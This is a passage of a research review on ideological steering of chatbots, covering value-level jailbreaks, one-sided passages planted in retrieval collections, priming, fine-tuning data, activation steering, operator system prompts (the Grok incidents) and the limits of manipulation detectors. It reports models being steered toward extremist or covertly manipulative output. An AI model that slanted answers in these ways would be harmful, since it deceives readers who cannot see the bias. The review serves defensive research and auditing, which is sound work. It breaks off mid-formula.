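A few words about political leaning were enough to change how these models judged partisan rhetoric. Some of the effect may come from the content of the messages. If the tweets that used name-calling mostly attacked people the left supports, left and right personas would judge them differently whatever the technique. Antelmi and colleagues mention a related possibility, that models have learned to associate certain techniques with certain political outlets.

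Both the instruction and the output differ greatly from MICM's. The persona was explicit, and the perspectives were ordinary ones that developers allow. The models could reply only with a number, such as a 4 for a right-wing slogan, so they wrote nothing that could influence a reader. They were also small (4 to 9 billion parameters) and old (one was Mistral 7B).

This evidence does not justify assuming that current models resist value-level jailbreaks, or quoting a success rate for the attacks. The study with the newest models did not measure the right outcome to settle either question, and the study that measured something close to a stance used a model that was also in MICM's experiment.

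| Study | What the researchers asked for | What they measured | What it can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Prejudiced assumptions that a text only implied, and unfair code | Whether a stereotype, hateful statement or unfair rule appeared, even if attributed to someone else | Late-2026 models still act on implied prejudice, most convincingly in code |
| Su and colleagues | Verdicts on moral questions, under attack | Whether the attacks could manipulate the verdicts | Attacks can shift moral judgements, including those of guardrail models |
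| Shen and colleagues | Views on contested topics from openly described personas | Stance, faithfulness to the persona, and harm | Openly stated values can lead an older model from a legitimate view to a harmful one |
| Pandey and colleagues | Political harms, openly | Whether the model fulfilled the request | Models from 2025 and earlier often needed no jailbreak for propaganda or revisionism |
| *It's the Thought that Counts* | Persuasion on harmful topics, openly | Whether the model attempted it | Leading models of 2025 would attempt harmful persuasion |
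| *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* | Persuasion on extreme topics, openly | Whether the model complied | Newer GPT and Claude models refuse open requests, and Gemini 3 Pro mostly doesn't |
| Antelmi and colleagues | Ratings of tweets and news under an open political persona | Stated likelihood of endorsement, from 1 to 5 | A stated political leaning changes how small models judge partisan rhetoric |

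## Who else can shift the values in an answer, and are readers affected?

With MICM, the person who steers the model also receives its answer, so he knows it has been steered. But other people can influence what a chatbot writes, such as the company that runs it or the author of a web page it consults. If one of them steers the model, the person who asked the question is deceived. The Mill Road resident might get a summary written from a taxpayer's perspective and assume it was neutral. She couldn't find the slant by rereading her question, because her question didn't cause it.

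There are at least five ways to do this, and they need very different access.

| Route | What the person must be able to do | Who that might be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slanted documents | Publish text that the system will later look up | Anyone who can post on a site the system reads |
| Earlier material in the conversation | Put text in front of the model before the question | Someone whose message or file the assistant stores |
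| Fine-tuning | Choose or supply training examples | A company adapting a model, or its data supplier |
| Internal activations | Run the model and alter its calculations | Whoever hosts a model with public parameters |
| Operator instructions | Edit the product's standing instructions | The company behind the product, or an employee |

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary political leanings, which developers don't exclude from a model's answers, so it covers cases related to value-level jailbreaks rather than the jailbreaks themselves. In some of the experiments, though, the models produced extremist content.

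### Slanted documents

Many chatbots look things up before they answer. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the system searches a large collection of text, often gathered from the open web, for the passages most relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Anyone who can get passages into that collection can influence the answer without access to the model or the conversation.

*Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) studies a version of this attack that uses only accurate passages. Suppose the Mill Road traders posted ten truthful articles about the cost of the bus lane and the lost parking. A chatbot that read only the five most relevant pages might find nothing about the passengers, and its summary would then favour the taxpayer even if the model itself didn't lean that way.

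To measure the effect, Wu and Saxena needed a number for which side a passage takes. They used an encoder, a model that turns each passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then took several passages that answer the same question from different sides, and found the direction in which the embeddings varied most. Since the topic was constant, they assumed that this direction reflected stance. The *polarization score* of a passage *d* is

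PS(*d*) = *u* · *E*(*d*)

where *E*(*d*) is the passage's embedding and *u* is that direction. Passages for and against a proposal should land on opposite sides of the average. As a check, GPT-5.2 rated 350 passages on a seven-point scale from opposition to support. The average rank correlation with the polarization scores was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both put the passages in the same order.

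The bias of an answer is then its score after the attack minus its score before. An answer that moved from −0.05 to 0.20 would have a bias of 0.25. This measure doesn't require agreement on what a neutral answer would be, because it compares the answer with what the system would otherwise have written. But a system whose sources were lopsided from the start would have a bias of zero.

The main experiment used 452 controversial questions and a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages, from which the system gave the model five passages per question. Wu and Saxena planted one, five or ten passages for each question. The answers moved toward the planted passages, and moved further when more were planted. Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 all moved by similar amounts, even though they were prompted to think critically about the retrieved passages. The effect was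 weaker on two other datasets with narrower questions, for which it is harder to write an accurate but one-sided passage.

Fact-checking would not have helped to identify the planted text. Of the sentences it could check, an automated fact-checker rated 73 to 79 per cent of the planted ones as supported, compared with 63 per cent of the genuine ones.

An attacker's passages must be more relevant than the genuine ones to be retrieved, and they must all lean the same way. Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, uses both facts to filter them out. It finds the level of relevance at which the polarization scores of the passages above differ most from those of the passages below, and discards every passage above that level. An attacker can avoid this by making the passages less slanted, but they will then have less effect on the answer.

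BiasDef reduced the bias in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6, depending on the model and dataset. For over 70 per cent of questions, it removed every planted passage from the five the model saw. It added about half a second per question. It also discarded useful material when there was no attack, and the system's score for retrieving relevant genuine passages fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

These results depend heavily on the polarization score, which Wu and Saxena used to select the planted passages, to filter them out and to measure the remaining bias. Any slant the score doesn't detect would go unnoticed at all three stages. Wu and Saxena consider framing and the choice of evidence secondary, and think neither is likely to change what users believe unless the underlying stance changes too. But the two Mill Road summaries differ only in framing and choice of evidence, and neither says whether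 the bus lane is a good idea.

### Earlier material in the conversation

A model's answer can depend on anything in its context, including material that has nothing to do with the question. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) asked three Claude models to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. Five examples of an unrelated task, thinking of a number, preceded the request. Depending on the condition, the numbers were random, lucky, taboo, associated with emergencies or used as code by extremists. Abram ran each condition 100 times and counted the guests in "dark" categories, which ranged from morally dubious characters to Nazis.

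Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, picked much the same mix of scientists, artists and activists whatever the numbers were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted the most, and after the extremist codes a few of its guest lists named only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, drifted a quarter to a half as far as Sonnet and never produced such a list.

The meaning of the numbers can't explain all of this. Sonnet's lists also became darker after random numbers, and even after lucky ones. When the examples contained nonsense words instead of numbers, Sonnet abandoned the dinner-party task in about 40 per cent of its answers and produced more nonsense. Abram concludes that there are two effects, one from the presence of odd examples and one from their associations. The second is the one that matters for steering values, and comparing the extremist codes with the random numbers would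 isolate it best. Abram's main figures instead compare each condition with a prompt that had no examples, so they combine the two effects.

Abram also argues that more capable models are more vulnerable because the examples can activate richer cultural associations in them. On this view, Haiku resisted because the examples didn't activate those associations, and its safety training had little to do with it. The evidence for this trend is thin because it comes from three models from one company, and the most capable, Opus, drifted less than the middle one. Abram suggests that Opus may have recognised the examples as irrelevant or had stronger safeguards against extremist output.

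In this experiment, the examples and the question were in the same prompt. Abram warns that someone could plant such material in the memory of an assistant that an unsuspecting person later uses, but did not test this. A guest list is also very different from commentary, although a dinner party for Nazi leaders hints at a value stance.

### Harmless-looking training data

Companies often adapt a general model by fine-tuning it on a small set of their own examples. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether this can change a model's politics by accident. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had a stronger model answer them from right-wing, left-wing and balanced perspectives. The answers were dry and factually defensible, stayed on economics and passed automated moderation. The researchers also made smaller sets that resembled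 what a business might use.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the resulting models about unrelated topics such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A judge model scored the political lean of each answer, and the shift on a question *p* was

Δ(*p*) = mean score after fine-tuning − mean score before

with positive numbers for a move to the left.

| Training data | Examples | Mean shift on other topics |
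| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace guidance centred on the affected employee | 50 | +0.15 |

Training on fifty pieces of workplace guidance moved GPT-4.1 almost as far left as training on 200 openly left-leaning economics answers. Training on balanced economics answers moved it slightly to the right of the original model, so a company can't assume that data it considers neutral will have a neutral effect. Models trained on right-leaning answers also became more likely to choose the right-hand road at a fork.

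Graham and colleagues asked each model for opinions on particular groups of people, using eight open questions. The original GPT-4.1 gave no extreme answers, but the model trained on right-leaning economics gave them 28 per cent of the time. A model trained on the musical tastes of a conservative country fan gave them 51 per cent of the time, although none of its training examples contained extreme views.

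Putting five of the training examples into the prompt, without fine-tuning, reproduced most of the shift on economics but little of it on other topics. Graham and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leads the model to adopt the persona of someone who would have written the examples, and then to answer everything as that person would.

The size of the effect varies with the model and the measure. In a repeat of the economics experiment on Gemma 3 12B, the shifts were only +0.09 and −0.04. A multiple-choice version that needed no judge model gave the same overall pattern for GPT-4.1. On an outside benchmark of survey questions, the partisan score changed little, from 0.05 to 0.07 after left-leaning training and to 0.01 after right-leaning training. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the leftward shift. It worked better against the rightward shift, which remained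 significant in only two of ten categories.

An attacker using this route would need to control the training data or persuade a company to use data he had prepared. But the results for workplace guidance suggest that the same shift in values can happen without an attacker, and neither the company nor its customers would have reason to suspect it.

### Changes inside the model

Someone who runs a model can also alter its activations, the internal numbers that Han and colleagues changed in order to strengthen particular values. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, did this with political leaning in Llama 3.1 8B. They fed it 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and recorded the activations of its attention heads, the components that determine how the words in a text affect one another. For each head, the difference between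 the two averages gave a direction *v* from conservative to liberal or the reverse. While the model was answering, they changed the quarter of its heads that best distinguished the two sides:

new output = old output + *α* × *σ* × *v*

Here *α* sets the strength of the push, and *σ* adjusts for how much each head's activations normally vary.

They measured the result with the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions. In English, the model's position moved as intended for all 11 wordings of the request. The directions came from English texts but also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

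However, steering could also damage the answers. At one strength, the average count of unusable answers in Turkish rose from 0.6 to 32.8 when the researchers steered towards liberal positions. In Romanian, it rose from 2.9 to 25.6 when they steered towards conservative ones. In English, it never exceeded 1.4. If an operator steered a chatbot this way in Turkish, users would probably complain that it was broken before anyone noticed a political slant.

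Ordinary users and outsiders can't use this method because it requires control of the running model. The evidence is also limited to one small model that had to pick from four fixed responses, so it can't show how the model's free writing would have changed. Gurgurov and colleagues also describe the Political Compass as a Western framework that may not suit other political cultures.

### Instructions from the operator

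The simplest way for an operator, the company behind a product, to steer its chatbot is to tell it what to say in a system prompt, which users often never see. Two incidents in 2025 showed what can happen when those instructions change. Both involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social media platform X.

In May 2025, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's policies (Newsday, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process, and promised further checks. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*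 adds that xAI did not identify the employee. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident, the company published Grok's system prompts.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, including praise for Hitler. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, reports that xAI was removing the "inappropriate" posts after complaints. This time the company described an accident. According to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update on the night of 7 July restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and these instructions were active for 16 hours.

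*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points instead to a change xAI made to Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks both Grok's training, including its instructions, and the material it draws on probably contributed. The two accounts are compatible, but only xAI can say how much each change mattered, and it has a stake in the answer.

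In both incidents the model was following its instructions, so nobody had to trick it, as they would in a value-level jailbreak of the MICM kind. The May incident still had the other features of one, because the output expressed a stance that xAI said it did not allow and that users had not asked for. Users noticed the steering because it was so clumsy that a question about baseball could get a reply about South Africa. An instruction to lead every news summary with a certain kind of crime might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

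### Do slanted suggestions change minds?

None of these studies of models shows that a slanted answer affects the person who reads it. Wu and Saxena do cite user experiments on Topic-FlipRAG, an earlier attack on retrieval, that reported a significant effect on people's opinions. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. Researchers set the assistant to favour one side of an issue, as an operator could, and then ask the writers for their own views on it.

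*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind with GPT-3. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that generated arguments that it was good, some with one that generated arguments that it was bad, and others without help. Afterwards everyone took a survey of attitudes to social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts.

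Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that a biased writing assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. People with the assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with it. Part of that could be laziness, because accepting a suggestion is easier than composing a sentence. The survey is better evidence that opinions changed, because people filled it in without the assistant, and those who had used it were significantly more likely to report the opinion it favoured. But the survey followed the writing task, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

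Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments wrote about social issues, such as whether the death penalty should be legal, while an assistant offered biased suggestions. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci points out that services such as Gmail and Google Docs already include assistants of this kind.

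According to Scientific American, the shift occurred even in people who used none of the suggested text, so seeing it was apparently enough. The researchers found that the information in the suggestions did not fully explain their influence.

Scientific American reports that participants tended not to see the suggestions as biased or to realise that their own views had changed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also told participants about the bias, either before or after the writing task, but neither warning reduced the effect. This suggests that a label saying a chatbot may be biased may not solve the problem.

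*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The people in this study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already determined which ideas they would see, and its suggestions arrived as they were working out what to say. The paper compares this with the way news organisations influence which issues the public considers important. It acknowledges that its evidence isn't strictly causal, but the evidence fits the finding that warnings failed. A warning can make someone examine a suggestion more carefully, but it doesn't supply anything the assistant left out. For example, the Mill Road resident could distrust every sentence of her summary and still not learn how many people ride the buses.

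These results cannot be applied directly to MICM. Ordinary people openly disagree about social media and the death penalty, and many participants may have had weak or mixed views that were easy to move. Readers might resist neo-Nazi commentary much more, but perhaps not if they failed to recognise it. Exposing thousands of unsuspecting people to it in an experiment would be hard to justify, so direct evidence may never exist. The tasks also differ. Someone who writes with an assistant has to think about its suggestions and may come to see the result as her own opinion, whereas someone reading a summary may barely think about it.

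Researchers have also studied values less than positions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) examined whether framing an argument in terms of values makes it persuasive. Participants rated their preference for defence spending from 1 to 8 before and after talking with a chatbot. A value-framed argument is closer to a value stance than a simple argument for one side is, but the study was small and exploratory.

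### Open persuasion

When a chatbot openly argues a case, its user can argue back. Experiments on this kind of persuasion show how well AI can change minds, but they don't show that a hidden slant works.

A chatbot can affect its user's opinion simply by disagreeing. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always opposed them, always supported them or gave a balanced view. Opinions changed among 59 per cent of those who faced opposition, 31 per cent of those who got a balanced view and 33 per cent of those who got support. Some people seem to reconsider whenever they discuss a subject, since a third did so even when the chatbot agreed with them. The difference between opposition and balance was statistically significant, but the difference between opposition and support was not, with fewer than 30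 people in each group.

Warnings seem to work better against open persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about an economic policy question. Each had a three-round conversation about it with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1. Beforehand, some read that AI models have biases which developers try to correct. Others read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and in the strongest version they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The warnings of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive.

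The contrast with the writing experiments may come from how easily people could correct for the bias. A participant who reads that ChatGPT favours the other party knows which way to correct and has an explicit argument to discount. The writers saw a stream of half-finished sentences, most of which probably resembled what they might have written anyway. However, the two studies used different tasks, topics and warnings, which could also explain the result.

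The warning also had a drawback. ChatGPT was defending the view that most economists hold, and people who had been told it was biased were harder to convince. A company that put the same warning on every political answer might protect some readers from slanted answers but would also make them more likely to dismiss accurate ones.

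## Can a steered answer be detected?

No study appears to have tested a detector on value-level jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues did not run one on MICM's outputs, but call for research on detecting the ideology of a model's answers. The evidence comes from related problems and varies with whether the detector sees the prompt, one answer, or many answers from the same system.

A company that runs a model can check users' prompts for steering. MICM reuses the same wording for every news event, so a company that had seen it once could search for it, at least until the attacker reworded it. But checking users' prompts wouldn't reveal steering that came from planted articles or the operator's instructions. The answer would still be slanted, and most researchers have looked for the slant there.

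### One answer at a time

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether software can detect from a single answer that a model is covertly influencing its user. They sorted covert influence into ten kinds. The most relevant here is political manipulation, which they define as implicitly supporting an ideology while playing down opposing views. Seven others are strategic vagueness, false authority, excessive caution, invented consensus, flattery of the user's existing beliefs, emotional manipulation and disinformation. The remaining two, insecure code and hidden advertising, have little to do with values.

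To score a detector, the researchers needed answers they knew to be manipulated or clean. They set up two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, to manipulate the user whenever a question touched on a chosen topic and to answer normally otherwise. Each kind of influence had two topics. For political manipulation, these were immigration, on which the models promoted right-wing extremist views, and equality, on which they promoted left-wing extremist views. Each kind of influence had 400 prompts, 4,000 in all, and about half led to a manipulated answer. Three AI security researchers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, labelled a tenth of the answers without knowing which were manipulated. On political manipulation, their majority verdict matched the intended label every time.

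The simplest detectors were classifiers trained on embeddings of the questions and answers. They did very well on new answers about the topic they were trained on, but very poorly when the same kind of influence appeared in answers about the other topic. For several of the ten kinds of influence, the F1 score fell below 0.15. (F1 combines the share of manipulated answers caught with the share of flagged answers that were actually manipulated, and a perfect detector scores 1.) The classifiers also flagged clean answers that shared vocabulary with manipulated ones, such as a factual account of what right-wing extremists think about immigration.

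Judge models did better. The researchers told the judge which kind of influence to look for in one condition, and in another asked only whether the answer contained any hidden manipulation. The table gives averages over all ten kinds of influence for five of the eleven judges. "Missed" is the share of manipulated answers the judge failed to flag, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of clean answers it wrongly flagged.

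| Judge | Told: missed | Told: false-positive rate | Not told: missed | Not told: false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 15% | 8% | 40% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

When not told what to look for, o3 missed more than half of the manipulated answers, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but also flagged two-thirds of the clean ones. Newer models weren't clearly better, since GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulated answers. Reasoning didn't reliably help either. QwQ-32B, the one judge whose reasoning the researchers could read, often explained manipulative answers away as harmless.

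Some of the false alarms may not be mistakes. An answer labelled clean might still have been vague or flattering, and a judge checking for any manipulation would be scored as wrong for flagging it. The misses are more clearly errors, because those answers did contain manipulation.

The researchers also gave three of the judges all ten definitions at once, which helped less than telling them which one to check for. GPT-5.4 missed 18 per cent and o3 missed 33 per cent, fewer than with no definitions, but their false-positive rates rose to 21 and 13 per cent.

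### Political manipulation on its own

The averages hide large differences between the ten kinds. These are the figures for political manipulation alone:

| Judge | Told: missed | Told: false-positive rate | Not told: missed | Not told: false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 23.9% | 0.5% |
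| Mistral Medium 3 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% |

Every judge in the table detected political manipulation almost perfectly when told to look for it, and Mistral Medium 3 did so even when it wasn't told. Giving the judges all ten definitions had very uneven effects. GPT-4.1 then wrongly flagged 88 per cent of the clean answers in the political set, while GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged only 6 per cent.

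Detectors would probably do worse on a value-level jailbreak than these results suggest. Srivastav and colleagues deliberately made the manipulation overt, and describe their test as a best case for detectors. An answer that promotes extremist views outright is easier to recognise than one that conveys them through emphasis. The clean answers may also have been too easy to recognise as clean. The models answered normally when a question fell outside the chosen topic, so most clean answers in the immigration setting were presumably about other topics. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often a judge would flag a harsh but lawful commentary on immigration.

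The same researchers found a subtler example in a small case study of publicly available models. One model's answer presented labour unions as wholly positive and left out the counterarguments. That answer is much closer to the Mill Road summaries, but human annotators identified it, and the judges' scores come from the induced answers.

### How many alarms would be right?

Half of the answers in the experiment were manipulated. In ordinary use, the *prevalence* of steering, meaning the share of all answers that really are steered, would probably be far lower, and most alarms could then be false even with a good detector. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. Srivastav and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' rule:

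precision = (*t* × *π*) / (*t* × *π* + *f* × (1 − *π*))

where *π* is the prevalence, *t* is the share of steered answers that the detector catches, and *f* is its false-positive rate.

GPT-4.1, when not told what to look for, caught 80 per cent of manipulated answers and wrongly flagged 19 per cent of clean ones. Suppose it checks 10,000 answers, of which 1 per cent are steered. It catches 80 of the 100 steered answers. It also flags 19 per cent of the 9,900 clean ones, which is 1,881. Its precision is

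80 / (80 + 1,881) ≈ 0.04

so about 4 per cent of its alarms are right. Someone would have to read 1,961 flagged answers to find 80 steered ones, and would still miss 20.

The next table applies the formula to this detector and to two of the better results for political manipulation.

| Detector | Precision at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, not told, average of all ten kinds | 32% | 4% | 0.4% |
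| GPT-5.4, not told, political manipulation | 52% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1, told, political manipulation | 91% | 49% | 9% |

If 1 per cent of answers were steered, about half of the alarms from even the detector in the last row would be false. Its false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it is based on 2 wrong flags among roughly 195 clean answers. The true rate could plausibly be 3 per cent, in which case about three quarters of the alarms would be false.

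Nobody knows how common value-level jailbreaks are, and the rate would depend on which conversations were checked. It might be tiny in a random sample of a chatbot's traffic but close to 100 per cent in the account of someone who used MICM all day. A company would therefore waste less effort by reviewing only the accounts with many alarms than by reviewing every alarm.

### Counting alarms across many answers

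An auditor who wants to know whether a system is steered doesn't have to identify the steered answers. Suppose she asks a chatbot 200 political questions and runs the same detector on the answers, with *t* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.19. A clean system would produce about

200 × 0.19 = 38

flags. If 10 per cent of the answers were steered, she would expect

20 × 0.80 + 180 × 0.19 ≈ 50

flags. The number from a clean system varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.19 × 0.81) ≈ 5.5. The 12 extra flags are therefore about 2.2 standard deviations, and a clean system would produce 50 or more only about 2 per cent of the time.

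This is useful evidence, even though the detector is nearly useless on single answers. But 200 answers are barely enough, because the steered system would produce fewer than 50 flags about half the time. With 1,000 answers, the gap would grow to 4.9 standard deviations. If only 1 per cent of the answers were steered, she would need about 20,000 answers for a gap of 2.2 standard deviations.

The calculation assumes the detector's errors are independent. They might not be if she asked 20 questions ten times each, because the detector could make the same mistake on all ten answers to a question. In the worst case, her 200 answers would carry no more information than 20, and the 12 extra flags would amount to only 0.7 standard deviations.

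It also assumes she knows how many flags a clean system would produce. If the false-positive rate for her questions were 25 per cent instead of 19, a clean system would produce 50 flags too. An error of that size is quite possible, because false-positive rates can vary widely between sets of questions. When GPT-4.1 wasn't told what to look for, it wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the clean answers in the set for strategic vagueness and 34 per cent in the set for flattery of users' beliefs.

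If she does know both rates, she can estimate the prevalence itself. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the notation used here, it is

estimated *π* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

and 50 flags out of 200 give (0.25 − 0.19) / (0.80 − 0.19) ≈ 0.10, the correct figure.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when *t* and *f* are close together. On political manipulation, *t* was 1.00 and *f* was 0.944 for Claude Opus 4 when it was not told what to look for. At these rates, one extra flag per hundred answers would raise the estimated prevalence by about 18 percentage points.

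A low number of flags can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judge models that check AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one set of conversations it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that the true defect rate can't be estimated from such a result unless people independently check some of the conversations.

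Comparing two chatbots, or two versions of one, is also difficult because the detector may make different errors on each. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects each side of a comparison separately, using representative hand-checked examples from that side. To do this, the auditor would have to check a sample of each chatbot's answers herself.

### Comparing a system with its own past

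*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) compares a chatbot's answers with its own earlier ones, without a judge model. It adapts a test that Levin and colleagues designed to show whether two chatbots use the same system prompt. The auditor writes a few open questions on a sensitive topic, collects several answers to each, then asks the same questions again later to get a second batch. She converts the answers to embeddings, averages each batch, and measures how similar the two averages are.

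To find out whether the difference could be due to chance, she pools the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two new batches, and measures the similarity again, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits differ at least as much as the real batches did, she counts the difference as a change.

The researchers simulated steering by changing the system prompts of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, the new prompts gave the model a religious outlook, and the test was right in 95 to 98 per cent of comparisons. In another, they gave the model a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it to let the belief shape its answers without mentioning it. The test was right in 98 to 100 per cent of these comparisons, even though the audit questions were about politics in general, not the theory. It was also right in all 50 comparisons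 that used a real system prompt from Grok 4.

The conspiracy experiment is the best evidence so far that a hidden outlook can be measured across many answers. But the test detects change, whatever the cause. The system prompt stayed the same in the control comparisons, so the results don't show whether the test can distinguish a new ideology from an ordinary update, such as an instruction to write shorter answers. Someone would have to read the answers to find out which kind of change had occurred. The test would also miss a chatbot that had been slanted since its launch, because there would be no change to detect.

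Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An auditor who tested 20 topics every week would run 1,040 tests a year, and at the 5 per cent threshold she could expect about 52 false alarms if nothing had changed. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this problem, which has standard statistical corrections.

Tests like these can reveal steering by an operator or through training data, because it affects everyone's answers. They can't reveal MICM, because the attacker's prompt affects only his own answers, and an auditor who asked the same chatbot about the same events would get ordinary answers.

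The company that runs the chatbot is better placed to detect a steered answer, since it has everyone's conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Claude models to label the values Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025. They found 3,307 distinct values, three-quarters of which appeared in fewer than 0.04 per cent of conversations, or about 120. Some of the rare values were undesirable and pointed to possible jailbreaks, which the researchers passed on to safety teams. This method is close to what detecting a value-level jailbreak would require, because it starts from the values in the answer rather than from a list of forbidden topics. The study doesn't establish how many jailbreaks such a search would miss.

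### What counts as neutral?

In their experiment, Srivastav and colleagues counted an answer as clean if they hadn't set the model up to manipulate it. This definition can't be applied to a deployed chatbot, which has no setting that turns manipulation on or off. The researchers regard what manipulation-free behaviour looks like as an open research problem, because the line between helpful persuasion and covert manipulation depends on the user and the context.

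An auditor who asks a model for a centrist answer and uses it as the baseline could miss the model's slant. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models gave similar answers when told to answer as a centrist and when given no instruction. An auditor comparing the two would have concluded that the models had no slant, yet their answers to the individual propositions of the Political Compass Test placed them on the libertarian left.

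The choice of questions matters too. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that a model's measured ideology depends on how researchers word and score the questions, so two auditors could disagree about a model that nobody had steered. Huang and colleagues found that the values Claude expressed varied with the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial events. If more users asked about politics before an election, the mix of values in a chatbot's answers would change without any steering. Kröger and Barkett's test avoids this problem by asking the system the same questions each time.

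A more balanced summary of the Mill Road vote would mention both the 60 parking spaces and the 9,000 passengers, but it would still have to put one first, and there is no rule for choosing which. An auditor could instead compare the chatbot's answers to matched political questions and check only whether it treats both sides alike.

### Scoring ideology and stance

MICM's outputs scored highly on the Ideological Alignment Score, but the score has limits as a detector. It applies to one named ideology, and Zhang and colleagues report no false-positive rate for it. A company screening millions of answers might also need a cut-off much higher than 6.

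A company that didn't know which ideology to expect would need a score for each. If it used 20 scores, each with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and independent errors, it would wrongly flag about 18 per cent of clean answers (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). Putting all the ideologies into one prompt might not help, since GPT-4.1's false-positive rate rose when it was given ten definitions.

Stance detection is an older and simpler task, in which a classifier decides whether a text is for or against something specific, such as the bus lane. It would probably label both Mill Road summaries neutral, since neither openly takes a side. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a review of how researchers analyse perspectives in text, explains that values are hard to spot because they are so abstract, though they leave some traces, such as mentions of goals and achievements.

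One method in that review may suit the bus-lane example better. It records which people and things a text associates with which moral ideas. In the first summary, the only people with a grievance are the traders, while in the second, the passengers who missed hospital appointments are people who need care. A program that recorded these associations in a few hundred summaries might find the pattern. It would still need a baseline, since traders may have more to complain about in most council votes.

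### Reading the model's activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations instead of its words. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes for political leaning. The researchers find a direction *u* in the activations that separates left-leaning from right-leaning text. For a new sentence with activations *h*, the sign of

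*u* · *h*

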